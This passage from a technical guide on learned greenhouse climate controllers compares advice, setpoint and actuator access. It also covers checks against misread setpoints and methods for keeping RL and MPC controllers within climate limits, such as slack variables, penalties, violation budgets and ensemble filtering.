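| Advice | Process computer, using settings a person entered | Nothing changes | Too slow for decisions that recur every few minutes |
| Setpoints | Process computer, using settings the controller sent | The rules keep running on the last settings | The last settings may not suit the next day's weather |
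| Actuators | Learned controller | Equipment may stay in its last position until something else takes over | No rules stand between a bad command and the crop |

Suppose the learned controller fails on a sunny winter afternoon, with the heating off and the vents 30% open. If it controlled the actuators directly and they stay in their last positions, the lettuce house from the first section cools from 18 °C to 5 °C in about 70 minutes after sunset, when it is 0 °C outside. If it could only change setpoints, the process computer closes the vents and starts the heating when the air temperature falls below its ventilation and heating setpoints.

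Advice is the safest level, but it suits only slow decisions, such as choosing a nutrient recipe or a target temperature for the week. A controller that updates its settings every five minutes does so 288 times a day, which is too many changes for a grower to review. Advice is also a good way to start. The Dutch company Blue Radix discusses its software's calculated setpoints with the grower before phasing in automatic control, according to HortiBiz's *FAQ autonomous growing by Blue Radix*.

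### What it costs to keep the process computer's rules

An optimiser that works through the process computer has less freedom than one that moves the vents itself. To measure the effect of this restriction, Panagopoulos and colleagues simulated the lettuce greenhouse for 28 days with Amsterdam weather. In one run, MPC set the heating, ventilation and CO2 dosing directly. In the other, MPC chose four thresholds every 15 minutes, and a rule-based controller used them to drive the equipment. The thresholds were the heating line, the ventilation line, the maximum humidity and the CO2 level at which dosing starts. Both versions planned six hours ahead and aimed to keep the air between 10 and 25 °C.

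To choose useful thresholds, the optimiser has to predict how the process computer will respond to them. The researchers therefore included a copy of the computer's rules in the optimiser's model. For each set of thresholds, the model calculates the heating, ventilation and dosing they would trigger, then the resulting climate and growth. The solver needs smooth functions, so the researchers rounded off the corners where the rules switch equipment on.

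| Result over 28 days | Direct MPC | MPC with rules | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry yield (g/m²) | 291.43 | 286.89 | −1.56% |
| CO2 use (g/m²) | 901.78 | 891.12 | −1.18% |
| Heating (kWh/m²) | 22.86 | 22.56 | −1.31% |
| Average computing time per decision (s) | 0.07 | 0.58 | About 8 times as long |

At the prices that Liu and colleagues use for the same lettuce model, the lost yield is worth 10 cents per square metre and the saved heat and CO2 are worth about 4 cents. Keeping the rules therefore costs about 6 cents per square metre over four weeks, or €600 per hectare. The extra half-second of computing is negligible.

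Panagopoulos and colleagues attribute the lower yield to the ventilation rules, which stop the optimiser from choosing the vent opening freely. About 0.6% more CO2 escaped through the vents than under direct control. On cool days the optimiser avoided using the vents to control temperature, so the gap could be wider in a hot summer.

The real cost could also be higher because the simulated rules were much simpler than those of a commercial process computer and did not cover screens, lamps or fogging. The optimiser was also given the exact state of the greenhouse and crop, and the simulation included no uncertainty. In practice, the optimiser's copy of the rules would be imperfect, so a threshold could produce more or less heating than predicted. The study did not compare either version with a grower's usual settings, so it measures the cost of the rules but not the benefit of the optimiser.

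### When the last setpoint is a bad one

Panagopoulos and colleagues argue that the rules add safety because they keep operating the equipment if the solver fails. The simulation did not test this because no solver failed during it. The protection also depends on the last thresholds the optimiser sent.

When the greenhouse is warm enough, any heating line below the current air temperature results in no heating, so choosing 14 °C over 2 °C has no economic benefit. The researchers added a small penalty for changing most of the thresholds, which helps the solver settle on one answer and avoids sudden jumps. But they let the heating line range from 0 to 35 °C, and the 10 °C minimum air temperature applied only within the optimiser's plan.

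If the optimiser set the heating line to 0 °C and then failed, the rules would keep running, but the crop could freeze. On a night of −5 °C with the vents shut, the lettuce house would settle at about −1 °C, because the heating increases only gradually as the air cools below the line. If the process computer rejected any heating line below 9 °C, the air would stay just above 5 °C even at −10 °C outside. Setpoint access is therefore much safer when each setting has a narrow permitted range.

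### The interface of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge

Researchers have also used setpoint access in real greenhouses. In 2018, Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands held the first Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, in which five teams grew cucumbers remotely for four months. Each team's software controlled a 96 m² compartment, and Dutch growers managed a sixth for comparison. Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence*, list the settings that the software could send:

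| Kind of setting | What the teams could set |
|---|---|
| Climate targets | Heating temperature, ventilation temperature, humidity deficit, CO2 concentration |
| Minimum outputs | Temperature of the floor pipes, temperature of the pipes at crop height, vent opening |
| Direct commands | Position of the energy screen, position of the blackout screen, lamps on or off |
| Timing | Minutes between irrigation turns |

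The humidity deficit is the amount of water vapour, in grams per cubic metre, that the air could still take up. Every five minutes, the settings went through the online platform LetsGrow.com to a Hoogendoorn process computer, and sensor readings came back the same way. People still pruned and harvested the crop, following weekly instructions from the teams.

This interface mixed setpoint and actuator access. A minimum vent opening of 100% in effect commands the vents to open fully, and a high minimum pipe temperature forces the heating on however warm the air is. Minimum outputs can therefore bypass the dead band that normally prevents heating and ventilation at the same time. One team, The Croperators, did this on purpose in November to dry the air after small spots of fungal disease appeared. It opened the vents on both sides of the roof and kept the floor pipes at 40 °C or more. Heat use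 rose steeply, but the air temperature rose much less. This was a reasonable response to disease, but the same two settings could waste a lot of heat if a controller chose them by mistake.

Another team, deep_greens, had trouble with its remote connection in October, and its crop received extremely little water for several days. Its harvest fell and never caught up. Hemming and colleagues attribute this to both problems together, so the effect of the lost connection alone is unknown. A process computer gives little protection against underwatering, because it applies the irrigation interval it is given, even a mistaken one.

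*Cherry Tomato Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Hemming, de Zwart and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar interface for the second Challenge, a six-month tomato crop. In the fourth Challenge, in 2024, the teams had no access to their software for most of the trial. *Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that all six algorithms ran for over two months without crashing. The algorithms wrote setpoints several days ahead to cover short connection failures.

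One of them nevertheless stopped watering its crop completely. It based irrigation on a weighing scale, and confusion over the instructions about how many pots should stand on the scale had caused the error. The organisers allowed the team to overrule it. "No irrigation" was a valid command from working software over a working connection, so only a check on the amount of water the crop had received would have caught the problem.

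A grower can also withhold settings that the controller has not learned to use. Wageningen researchers did this in a 2023 cucumber trial, which Dieleman, Petropoulou and colleagues describe in *AGROS*. An RL controller set the heating temperature, lamps, CO2 and screens, but not irrigation or fruit pruning, which it had not trained on. The compartment used the growers' settings for the first three weeks, and the controller took over once the first fruits had set. Temperatures then fluctuated more than in the other compartments, but the crop stayed healthy and produced well.

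### Three tiers at Great Lakes Greenhouses

The technology company Koidra divided control into three tiers at Great Lakes Greenhouses, a large cucumber grower in Ontario. Tran (2025) describes the system on Koidra's behalf in *Energy-efficient AI-powered Autonomous Greenhouses*. The top tier makes daily decisions from crop records and the weather forecast. The middle tier adjusts climate setpoints every five minutes. The bottom tier, a Hoogendoorn process computer, operates the equipment in real time. If the upper tiers fail, the process computer can keep running on its existing settings.

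In the first two trials, the growers controlled the lamps themselves, and at times irrigation too, although the software was designed to control both. This caused problems early on because the software planned the climate around its own lighting schedule while the growers followed a different one. A plan based on the wrong lighting schedule gets both the heating and the CO2 wrong, so any controller with partial access needs to read the settings it cannot change. Koidra changed the software to detect settings that someone else controlled and plan around them.

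Connecting to the process computer was harder than Koidra expected. The Hoogendoorn model on site had no programming interface, which would let other software read and change settings directly. Koidra's engineers instead used screen automation, in which software operates the computer's screen as a person would. Character recognition converted the numbers on the screen into data. Tran reports that this worked, but that early assumptions about programming interfaces had used up a lot of engineering time.

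Some manufacturers now provide a proper link. Hoogendoorn and LetsGrow built one for the Challenge, and Priva, another maker of process computers, connects its machines to Blue Radix's algorithms through a programming interface. A grower should check whether such a link exists before choosing a learned controller.

### Misread and mistyped setpoints

Screen automation can cause errors that a programming interface largely avoids. Character recognition can miss a decimal point or confuse an 8 with a 3. The software can also type a number into the wrong box if a window has moved, or keep reading the same values from a frozen screen. Tran reports no such errors at Great Lakes, but their effects are easy to estimate with the lettuce model.

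Suppose the heating line should be 18.5 °C and the ventilation line 20 °C, but a lost decimal point turns 18.5 into 185. On a 5 °C night, the heating runs at full power while the vents open to let the heat out. The air settles at about 21.5 °C, which is too mild to trigger a temperature alarm. Heat use rises from 66 to 150 W/m², which costs about €1,300 more per hectare over a 12-hour night. If the decimal point instead moves one place to the left, the heating line becomes 1.85 °C. At −5 °C outside, the greenhouse then cools to about half a degree above freezing.

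A programming interface does not prevent mistakes with units. The irrigation interval was in minutes in the first Challenge and in seconds in the fourth. If someone moved a controller from one to the other without converting, a 30-minute interval would become 30 seconds and the drippers would run for most of the day.

| Error | Example | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or misplaced decimal point | 18.5 becomes 185 or 1.85 | Permitted range for each setting |
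| Confused digit | 18 becomes 13 | Largest allowed change per update |
| Wrong box | Ventilation line of 24 °C entered as the heating line | Ventilation line must stay above the heating line |
| Wrong unit | 30 minutes becomes 30 seconds | Permitted range, and a trial entry before the first crop |
| Frozen screen | Air temperature unchanged for an hour | Comparison with a separate sensor |
| Valid but harmful command | Irrigation stops | Minimum daily water for the crop |

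Panagopoulos and colleagues required the ventilation line to be at or above the heating line to avoid heating and cooling at once. The same rule can catch a value entered in the wrong box. In practice, a gap of at least 1 °C between the two lines is safer.

After changing a setting, the software should also read it back and compare it with the intended value. The read-back should use a separate source, such as the process computer's log, because the same character recognition may repeat its own mistake. The equipment's response provides a further check. If the heating line is well above the air temperature and the pipes are still cold after half an hour, either the setting did not arrive or the heating has failed.

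When a value fails a check, the simplest response is to keep the last accepted one and alert the grower. Correcting it automatically is riskier because a value of 185, for example, could have been 18.5 or a misread 18.

### What commercial autopilots can command

Commercial products also work through the process computer's settings. Blue Radix's Crop Controller sets the heating and ventilation temperatures and the minimum and maximum limits for the heating pipes and windows, according to Vegetable Growers News' *Rijk Zwaan completes autonomous growing trial* (2022). As in the Challenge, those limits give it more power than the word "setpoint" suggests, because the process computer can't adjust the windows if their minimum and maximum openings are equal.

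Crop Controller calculates its settings 48 hours ahead in five-minute steps. If the internet connection fails, the process computer continues with the stored values, which are no longer updated with new forecasts. HortiBiz quotes Blue Radix's advice to check the settings during such a failure and adjust them if necessary. A stored plan is better than a single frozen setpoint because it still has different settings for day and night, but by the second day its forecast may be badly out of date.

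Koidra's commercial product, KoPilot, also controls through setpoint values, according to Koidra's *Demo for Horticulture industry*. The customer can let Koidra's AI choose the values or can write spreadsheet-like formulas for them. GreenTech's trade-show listing, *KoPilot*, also lists boundaries, alarms and an operator override. Dao, who works for Koidra, describes in *Measuring improvements in smart growing across 2025* how KoPilot ran in an eggplant greenhouse at DC Farms from May to November 2025, where it also controlled irrigation.

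Two other products differ mainly in how often they update and how far ahead they plan. IUNU's Intelligent Setpoint Control monitors the crop with cameras and sets the climate from a three-day plan, according to Greenhouse Grower's *IUNU Launches New Autonomous Climate Control Technology*. Source.ag's irrigation product updates the process computer's settings every 15 minutes and does not need a constant internet connection.

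These descriptions come mostly from the vendors. Before signing a contract, a grower should ask for a list of every setting the product can change, with the permitted range for each and whether the product or the process computer enforces it.

The same questions apply to a language-model agent, which uses a model like the one behind ChatGPT to choose actions and carry them out through other software. An agent that works through the process computer's screen can change anything its login allows, which may include the alarm thresholds and the storm setting. It should have its own account, restricted to the settings it needs. The same precaution applies to screen automation like Koidra's.

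### A rule for choosing the level of access

The grower should grant the lowest level of authority that works for each setting. If a person can make the decision as often as necessary, advice is enough. If the decision is needed more often than a person can make it, and the process computer has a suitable setpoint, the controller should send a value for that setpoint within a permitted range. The range is narrow enough if the crop would survive with the setting stuck at either end until somebody arrives.

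Direct actuator access makes sense only when the process computer has no suitable setpoint, or when a trial in that greenhouse shows that the computer's rules reduce performance more than their protection justifies. Even then, the process computer must be able to take back control of the equipment before harm begins. Direct access to heating and vents is rarely worth the risk, because the rules reduced yield by only 1.56% in the lettuce simulation. Lamps and screens are better candidates, because both have already been commanded directly in the Challenge.

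Applied to the winter tomato house from the previous section, the rule gives the following levels. The ranges are examples.

| Setting | Access | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrient recipe, weekly temperature target | Advice | A person decides |
| Heating line | Setpoint | 10 to 22 °C |
| Ventilation line | Setpoint | At least 1 °C above the heating line, at most 28 °C |
| CO2 target | Setpoint | At most 1,000 ppm |
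| Minimum pipe temperature | Setpoint | At most 40 °C |
| Minimum vent opening | Setpoint | At most 10%, and zero during a storm, frost or snow |
| Irrigation interval | Setpoint | Set by the crop adviser, with a minimum daily amount of water |
| Lamps | Actuator | On or off, unless the electrical load is too high |
| Screens | Actuator | 0 to 100% closed, but fully open for snow |
| Alarm thresholds and hard limits | None | Only authorised people can change them |

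## Limits written into the controller itself

A permitted range for each setting stops a heating line of 185 °C from reaching the process computer, but it does not ensure that the greenhouse stays warm or dry enough. The learned controller also needs climate limits in its own calculations. Engineers have four main ways to add them.

| Method | Form of the limit | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
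| Slack variables in MPC | A limit on the plan, with a price for each degree beyond it | The limit never leaves the optimiser without a plan. If the price is high enough, the plan breaches the limit only when no plan can avoid it |
| Fixed penalty in RL | A deduction from the reward for each breached step | Nothing. Breaches only become less profitable |
| Violation budget in RL | A maximum total of breaches per crop | At best, an average close to the budget in conditions like those in training |
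| Pessimistic filtering | A ban on actions predicted to come too close to the limit | A low probability of a breach, if the models' disagreement reflects their true error |

Each method relies on a model or simulator that may be wrong, so none replaces a hard limit in the process computer. They are still useful, because a controller that plans around a limit will rarely trigger the equipment that enforces it.

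### Slack variables in MPC

The simplest way to enforce a climate limit in model predictive control (MPC) is to reject any plan that crosses it. This fails when every available plan crosses the limit. Suppose the lettuce house is at its minimum of 10 °C on a night when the outside air is −5 °C, with the vents shut and the heating at 60 W/m². The heating can rise by at most 15 W/m² every 15 minutes. Even at that rate, the air falls to 9.55 °C after 15 minutes, is still at 9.58 °C after 30, and passes 10 °C only after 45. The problem is infeasible, so the solver returns no usable plan when the greenhouse needs heat.

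A slack variable prevents this. It is an extra number, written σ, by which the optimiser can loosen a limit at one step of the plan, for a price w:

minimise: running cost + w · (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_N)

subject to: T_min − σₖ ≤ Tₖ ≤ T_max + σₖ and σₖ ≥ 0, at every step k

Here Tₖ is the predicted temperature at step k, and N is the number of steps in the plan. In the example, the optimiser would set σ to 0.45 at the first step, 0.42 at the second and zero from the third. It now has a plan, which raises the heating as fast as the rate limit allows.

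The price w determines whether the controller prevents breaches that it could avoid. At the heat price that Liu and colleagues use, keeping the lettuce house one degree warmer costs about 0.08 cents per square metre per hour with the vents closed, or 0.2 cents with them fully open. If w is below that cost, the optimiser saves money by letting the house cool below its minimum temperature. If w were 1 cent per degree per hour, it would let the house get that cold only when heating could not prevent it.

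A high penalty for exceeding a limit does not help if the model is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Greenhouse Climate Control* (Mallick, Airaldi and colleagues, 2024) used slack variables for temperature, humidity and CO2 in the simulated lettuce house. Initially, one degree of slack for one step counted about 130 times as much in the objective as full heating for the same step. However, the optimiser's model had random errors of up to 20% in each of its 28 parameters, and in the first simulated crop humidity stayed above its 70% limit almost the whole time. The penalty can hardly have been the cause, since after training a controller of the same design kept humidity below 70% apart from a few short breaches.

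### A fixed penalty in the reward

An RL controller does not solve for a plan when it runs, so it has no constraints to loosen. Researchers instead subtract a penalty from its reward during training. Xiao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Grower-in-the-loop interactive reinforcement learning for greenhouse climate control*, used the simplest version while studying how growers' advice could speed up training:

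reward = profit − penalty

The penalty is 5.24 × 10⁻³ Dutch guilders per square metre for every hourly step in which the climate breaks any limit. The limits are 6.5 to 40 °C, at most 1,500 ppm of CO2 and at most 90% humidity. At the study's heat price, an hour of full heating at 150 W/m², the maximum in other studies of this greenhouse, costs:

150 W/m² × 3,600 s × 6.35 × 10⁻⁹ guilders/J = 3.43 × 10⁻³ guilders/m²

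One hour of full heating is therefore worth its cost if it prevents a one-hour breach. If preventing that breach takes two hours of full heating, the heating costs 6.86 × 10⁻³ guilders, which is more than the penalty, so a controller that maximises this reward would accept the breach.

The larger problem is that the penalty is the same for a breach of 0.1 °C as for one of 10 °C. At −20 °C outside, full heating holds the lettuce house at only 4.6 °C, so a breach of the 6.5 °C minimum is unavoidable. An hour with the heating on costs 8.67 × 10⁻³ guilders in heat and penalty, against 5.24 × 10⁻³ with the heating off. The immediate reward is therefore higher with the heating off, even though the house would freeze in about 17 minutes. The only incentive to heat is indirect, because a colder house takes longer to recover and so adds breached hours later.

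The penalty applies once per step, however many limits the climate breaks. If the greenhouse is already too humid in a given hour, letting it also become too cold does not increase the penalty.

The penalty is also small compared with the damage it represents. Eight hours in breach of the limits cost 0.042 guilders, about 2% of the 1.91 guilders that the standard RL controller earned over a 56-day test crop. In a real greenhouse, eight hours of frost could destroy the crop. Xiao and colleagues chose a fixed penalty because it was simple and easy to tune, but they note that a graded one would also work.

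A graded penalty grows with the size of the breach:

penalty = λ × distance outside the permitted range

Van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues (2026) use graded penalties in *Stochastic model predictive control with reinforcement learning for greenhouse production systems*. They charge €0.003 per square metre for each degree below the minimum in each half-hour step. Converting each of the two penalties into minutes of full heating at that study's heat price allows them to be compared.

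| Depth of a one-hour breach | Fixed penalty | Graded penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 °C | 92 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 °C | 92 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10 °C | 92 minutes | 187 minutes |

A graded penalty, which grows with each degree beyond the limit, encourages the controller to keep a breach shallow even when it can't avoid one. A fixed penalty for crossing the limit deters shallow breaches more strongly. A reward can combine a small fixed penalty with a graded one.

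Either way, somebody has to choose the penalty coefficients, and RL is sensitive to them. Van Laatum and colleagues found in preliminary tests that changing the coefficients by a factor of ten substantially altered the trained controller. If the penalties are too large, the controller becomes overcautious, and if they are too small, it breaches the limits too often. Developers usually train the controller, inspect the breaches, adjust the coefficients and train again.

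### A violation budget for the whole crop

Constrained RL automates that adjustment. The grower sets the total amount of violation that is acceptable over a crop, and training finds the penalty that keeps the average close to it:

maximise average profit, subject to average C ≤ d

C is the total violation and d is the budget. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues applied this method to the lettuce model with a budget of 0.7. For each half-hour step, C increases by the sum of these amounts:

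| Breach | Added to C per half hour |
|---|---|
| CO2 outside 500 to 1,600 ppm | 0.00005 per ppm |
| Air below 10 °C | 0.003 per °C |
| Air above 20 °C | 0.005 per °C |
| Humidity above 80% | 0.0007 per percentage point |

Training combines profit and violation in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L = profit − λ · (C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the price of violation. The RL algorithm adjusts the controller to increase L, and after every four simulated crops a second rule adjusts the price:

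new λ = old λ + 0.01 × (C − 0.7)

If C averages 0.858, λ rises by 0.0016, which slightly increases the penalty for breaches in the next crops. If C averages 0.6, λ falls by 0.001. λ starts at 1 and must stay between 0.05 and 50. Over a training run of about 2,000 simulated crops, these small changes should bring the average violation close to the budget.

Liu and colleagues also added the time of day to the controller's inputs and replaced its standard neural network with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns the shape of the function on each connection.

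| Controller | Profit (€/m²) | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RL with a fixed penalty scale | 3.782 ± 0.146 | 0.858 ± 0.027 |
| Budget only | 3.543 ± 0.061 | 0.695 ± 0.026 |
| Budget, new network and time of day | 3.892 ± 0.147 | 0.698 ± 0.029 |

The full version reduced total violation by 18.65%, from 0.858 to 0.698, a difference more than five times the spread. Humidity breaches fell by 20.3%, CO2 breaches by 15.6% and temperature breaches by 9.2%.

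The effect on profit is much less certain. Profit rose by 2.91%, but with a spread of 3.78 percentage points, so the true change could be zero or negative. The budget alone reduced profit by 6.32%. Adding the new network and the time of day as an input more than recovered that loss on average, but these changes might also have raised profit without a budget. A fair estimate of the budget's cost would require comparing the full version with a controller that has the same network and inputs but no budget, which the published profit comparison does not include.

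### Why a budget is not a hard limit

A budget limits only the total violation, so a single severe violation can stay within it. Seven and a half hours at −5 °C is 15 half-hour steps at 15 °C below the minimum. At 0.003 per degree per step, this adds 0.675 to C, which is within the budget of 0.7, although a real lettuce crop would probably not survive. The same budget would also allow 25 hours of completely saturated air, or humidity half a percentage point too high for the whole 40 days.

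The budget also applies to an average over many simulated crops. The final controller averaged 0.698, with a spread of 0.029. If that spread describes individual runs and is roughly symmetrical, almost half of them exceeded the budget of 0.7. A grower has only one crop at a time, and that crop can exceed the budget even when the average doesn't.

Most importantly, nothing enforces the budget after training. The multiplier is used only during training, and the finished network does not receive a count of the violations so far. Given the same inputs, it would behave the same way after a month with no violations as after a month with many.

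The result also depends on how closely the greenhouse resembles the simulation. Liu and colleagues gave the controller perfect six-hour weather forecasts in both training and testing. They varied the model's parameters by up to 2.5%, but drew new values every half hour, which would let many of the errors cancel out. In a real greenhouse, a leaky roof or an undersized boiler makes the model wrong in the same direction every night. With real forecasts and persistent errors, the total could be well above 0.7.

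A budget can still be useful for harm that builds up gradually, such as fungal disease from wet leaves, if the grower makes three changes. Each hazard needs its own budget, because the combined total counts a harmless CO2 level of 400 ppm, roughly that of outdoor air, as much as air 1.7 °C too cold. Each budget should cover a short period, for example six hours of leaf wetness in any week, so that a month of good conditions cannot offset one bad night. The process computer should track each budget from sensor readings while the crop grows, and alert the grower before it runs out.

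The total should also give every day the same weight, because discounting later violations makes no sense for disease. RL usually discounts later rewards, and the study's formal definition of the budget discounts later violations in the same way. With the study's training discount of 0.98 per half hour, a violation would count only 38% as much as the same violation a day earlier.

### Combining RL and MPC when the model is wrong

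RL handles climate limits poorly. MPC handles them more precisely but depends on its model at every step, whereas an RL controller can be trained on many versions of the greenhouse. Several research groups have combined the two methods, and they allow for model error in different ways.

The easiest way to build a limit into a controller is to leave a margin. The controllers in *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* planned for a humidity limit of 78% instead of 80%. The combined controller simulates a trained RL policy to find a promising climate for the end of the planning period, and the MPC plan must end close to it. The study compared this controller with RL alone and MPC alone in 30 versions of the lettuce greenhouse, with parameters varied by up to 5%. RL alone made the most money when the other two planned only a short way ahead, but it earned part of its profit by breaking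 the limits. Once the penalties for breaches were subtracted, it scored lowest at every planning length.

A second method is to test each plan on many models. Van Laatum and colleagues drew random sets of parameters, simulated the same plan with each, and minimised the sum of the costs:

minimise: cost in model 1 + cost in model 2 + … + cost in model S

The number of models, S, was 10 or 20 in the experiments described in most detail. The cost function for each model includes the graded penalties, because strict limits could become impossible to meet in some models. The combined version also simulates the RL policy in every model and uses the results to guide the plan. The table gives averages over ten simulated 40-day crops, in euros per square metre. Both MPC controllers planned one hour ahead.

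| Controller | Profit | Penalty for breaches | Profit minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL alone | 3.905 | 1.323 | 2.582 |
| MPC with sampled models | 3.294 | 1.029 | 2.265 |
| RL and MPC with sampled models | 3.641 | 1.094 | 2.547 |

The combination incurred 17% less penalty than RL alone and earned 7% less profit. It outperformed MPC only because it earned more profit, as its penalty was slightly higher. Removing the requirement to end near the RL policy's climate lowered profit and slightly reduced breaches. RL therefore helped the controller account for profit further ahead, but it did not make the climate safer. The two MPC versions performed almost equally with plans of six hours or more.

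These penalties are sizeable. If they came only from humidity, a total of 1.094 could mean either running 0.8 percentage points above the limit for the entire crop cycle or about 39 hours of saturated air. The total is the same in both cases, although the first is probably harmless and the second encourages disease. A vendor's violation score has the same weakness, so a grower should also ask how long the longest breach lasted and how far the largest one went past the limit.

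Adding up the penalties across models also gives too little weight to rare dangers. If one model in ten predicts air 5 °C below the minimum and the other nine predict no breach, the plan gets the same penalty as if all ten had predicted air half a degree below it. This is reasonable for a cool night but not for frost.

The July 2026 tomato study by van Laatum and colleagues adds a choice between two plans. At each step the controller calculates an MPC plan and the RL policy's plan for the next hour, scores both with the same objective, and applies the first command of the better one. The combination had fewer breaches and lower running costs than RL alone in weather that the RL policy had not trained on. But the choice is not a safety check, because the score combines profit with penalties, and the controller can still pick the plan with the worse breach if that plan earns enough.

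Mallick and colleagues instead let the controller correct itself from experience. Their MPC optimiser has 39 adjustable numbers, including all 28 model parameters and the penalty weights for violating constraints. After each simulated crop, an RL algorithm compares the objective values the optimiser predicted with those that occurred, and changes each number by at most 5%. Over 100 crops, total constraint violation fell from a high level to near zero. In a further 100 test crops, it was close to that of an MPC controller with a perfect model and lower than that of every other controller tested.

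One of those was an MPC controller that tested its plans on up to 20 sampled models. It reduced violations compared with ordinary MPC, but not to a satisfactory level, and lettuce yield fell as the number of samples rose. With 20 models it needed 1.2 seconds per decision, while the learned controller needed 0.04 seconds.

Here too, profit figures from this kind of simulation are misleading without the violation figures. Ordinary MPC with the wrong model had some of the highest yields and profits and some of the worst violations, because in the lettuce model, high CO2 and humidity still improve results at levels that would be dangerous in a real greenhouse.

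This kind of learning would be hard to do in a working greenhouse. A hundred 40-day crops would take 11 years, and the first crop was too humid for almost all of its 40 days. A grower would need to train the controller mostly in a simulator and allow only small corrections on the real crop.

### Which limits the controller may learn

Mallick and colleagues describe their method as learning the parameters of the constraints as well as those of the model and the objective. Learning adjusts the penalty for breaching the limits and the model that predicts whether a plan will breach them, but the limits themselves, such as 70% humidity, stay fixed.

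A change in the model can still move a limit in practice. Suppose the humidity limit is 70%. If the learned model overestimates humidity by 3 percentage points, the optimiser will keep the real greenhouse at or below 67%, which adds a useful margin, but if it underestimates humidity by the same amount, the real limit becomes 73%. Mallick and colleagues point out that the model that gives the best control is not necessarily the most accurate one, and they let each parameter vary from 50% to 150% of its true value. The controller's predictions are therefore poor evidence that it is keeping its limits, which only a sensor can show.

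The controller's penalty on slack also needs a minimum, because in the study it can take any positive value. If it fell by the maximum 5% after every crop, it would shrink by 99.4% in 100 crops. The learning algorithm's own fixed penalty for violations makes this unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

A controller should never learn the limits that protect people or the building, because it could discover that one is too loose only by causing harm. It can safely learn to tighten other limits, but a person should approve any change that loosens them.

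| Quantity | May the controller learn it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| CO2, wind, snow and electrical limits | No | The regulator, builder, insurer or electrician sets them |
| Frost trigger | No | The grower and crop adviser set it |
| Margin inside a limit | Yes | The controller may widen it, but only a person may narrow it |
| Price of a soft breach | Yes | It must stay above the cost of preventing the breach |
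| Model parameters | Yes | They stay within a plausible range, and sensors measure the breaches |

The margin is the best candidate for automatic adjustment. The controller can record its humidity prediction errors each day and set the margin to cover 95% of those from the past month. If 95% of readings were no more than 2 percentage points above the prediction, the controller would keep predicted humidity at or below 78% to stay within an 80% limit. If a vent motor begins to stick and the errors grow to 4 points, the controller would lower that ceiling to 76% without anyone noticing the fault first. The grower should still receive an alert, because a widening margin is often an early sign that something has broken.

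### Discarding risky actions

The best-known field test of limits inside a learned controller comes from building cooling. In 2022, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and the equipment maker Trane used reinforcement learning to control chillers, which cool water for air conditioning, at two commercial sites (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). The controller reduced energy use by about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

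Its safeguard uses an ensemble, a group of models trained to make the same prediction. For each candidate action, the models predict the quantity that has a limit. Where they have seen plenty of similar data, they tend to agree, and elsewhere their predictions spread out. The controller discards an action if:

mean prediction + k × spread > upper limit

The spread is the standard deviation of the predictions, and a larger k makes the controller more cautious. For a lower limit, the rule subtracts k times the spread from the mean and discards the action if the result is below the limit. The controller then chooses the best of the remaining actions.

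In an invented example, the minimum allowed air temperature is 10 °C, k is 2, and the models predict the temperature one hour ahead.

| Candidate action | Mean | Spread | Mean − 2 × spread | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat at 40 W/m² | 10.3 °C | 0.4 °C | 9.5 °C | Discard |
| Heat at 50 W/m² | 11.2 °C | 0.4 °C | 10.4 °C | Keep |
| Heat at 20 W/m² with a new screen closed | 11.5 °C | 1.2 °C | 9.1 °C | Discard |

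The third action is the cheapest and has the highest average predicted temperature. The controller discards it because the models have little data on the new screen and their predictions of its effect differ. The rule keeps the controller close to conditions covered by the data, so it is slow to find better ones. A grower could address this by testing the screen on a mild day and adding the results to the data.

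Unlike with a penalty, no amount of profit can make the controller choose a discarded action. But this method only limits the probability of a breach. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the spread measures them correctly, an action exactly at the edge with k = 2 has about a 2% chance of breaching the limit. An optimiser tends to choose actions at the edge, and doing so every 15 minutes would cause about two breaches a day.

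The spread can also be far too small. Models trained on the same records share the same gaps and faulty sensors, so they can agree on a wrong answer. If a thermometer reads 2 °C too high, every model learns the same error, and the spread does not reveal it. The rule also needs a fallback for when it discards every candidate action, as it might on a very cold night. The sensible fallback is the action with the highest mean − k × spread, which on such a night would be full heating with the vents shut.

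Results from chillers apply only partly to greenhouses. Chilled water responds more predictably than a transpiring crop, and a building that is slightly too warm for an hour recovers completely. The chiller sites also had engineers who could revise the list of limits when it proved incomplete.

Field trials in cooling have continued with other methods. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained on operating records. In a 2,000-hour test in a working data centre, it saved 14 to 21% of the cooling energy without violating the safety limits. In greenhouse research, the method most similar to the chiller rule is MPC with sampled models, which van Laatum and colleagues have tested only in simulation. Their version adds up the predicted costs instead of discarding an action when the models disagree,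 so it is less cautious about rare dangers.

### Choosing a method for each limit

For the winter tomato house in the earlier sections, a slack variable or a graded penalty suits the night minimum of 16 °C because an occasional cool hour does little harm. The penalty only has to exceed the cost of the heat. Leaf wetness also needs a cumulative weekly limit. A mistake at the 32 °C limit is more serious, so that limit justifies a margin based on recent prediction errors.

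The hard limits should also be written into the controller, even though the process computer enforces them. If the process computer closes all vents when the wind reaches 15 m/s, the controller's model should include that rule, and its plan should close the vents whenever the forecast wind speed exceeds, say, 13 m/s. The controller can then dry the air before a storm, while the vents can still be opened. Without the rule, it would plan to ventilate during the storm and miscalculate both humidity and heating.

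The same applies to snow. When the process computer opens the screen and heats the space under the roof to 18 °C, heat use rises sharply for several hours. A controller whose model includes this rule can warm the pipes gradually beforehand and keep the lamps off if the electrical connection is near its limit. Without the rule, the model cannot explain the heat loss, and the controller may send a command to close the screen, which the process computer then has to block.

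## Limits enforced between the controller and the equipment

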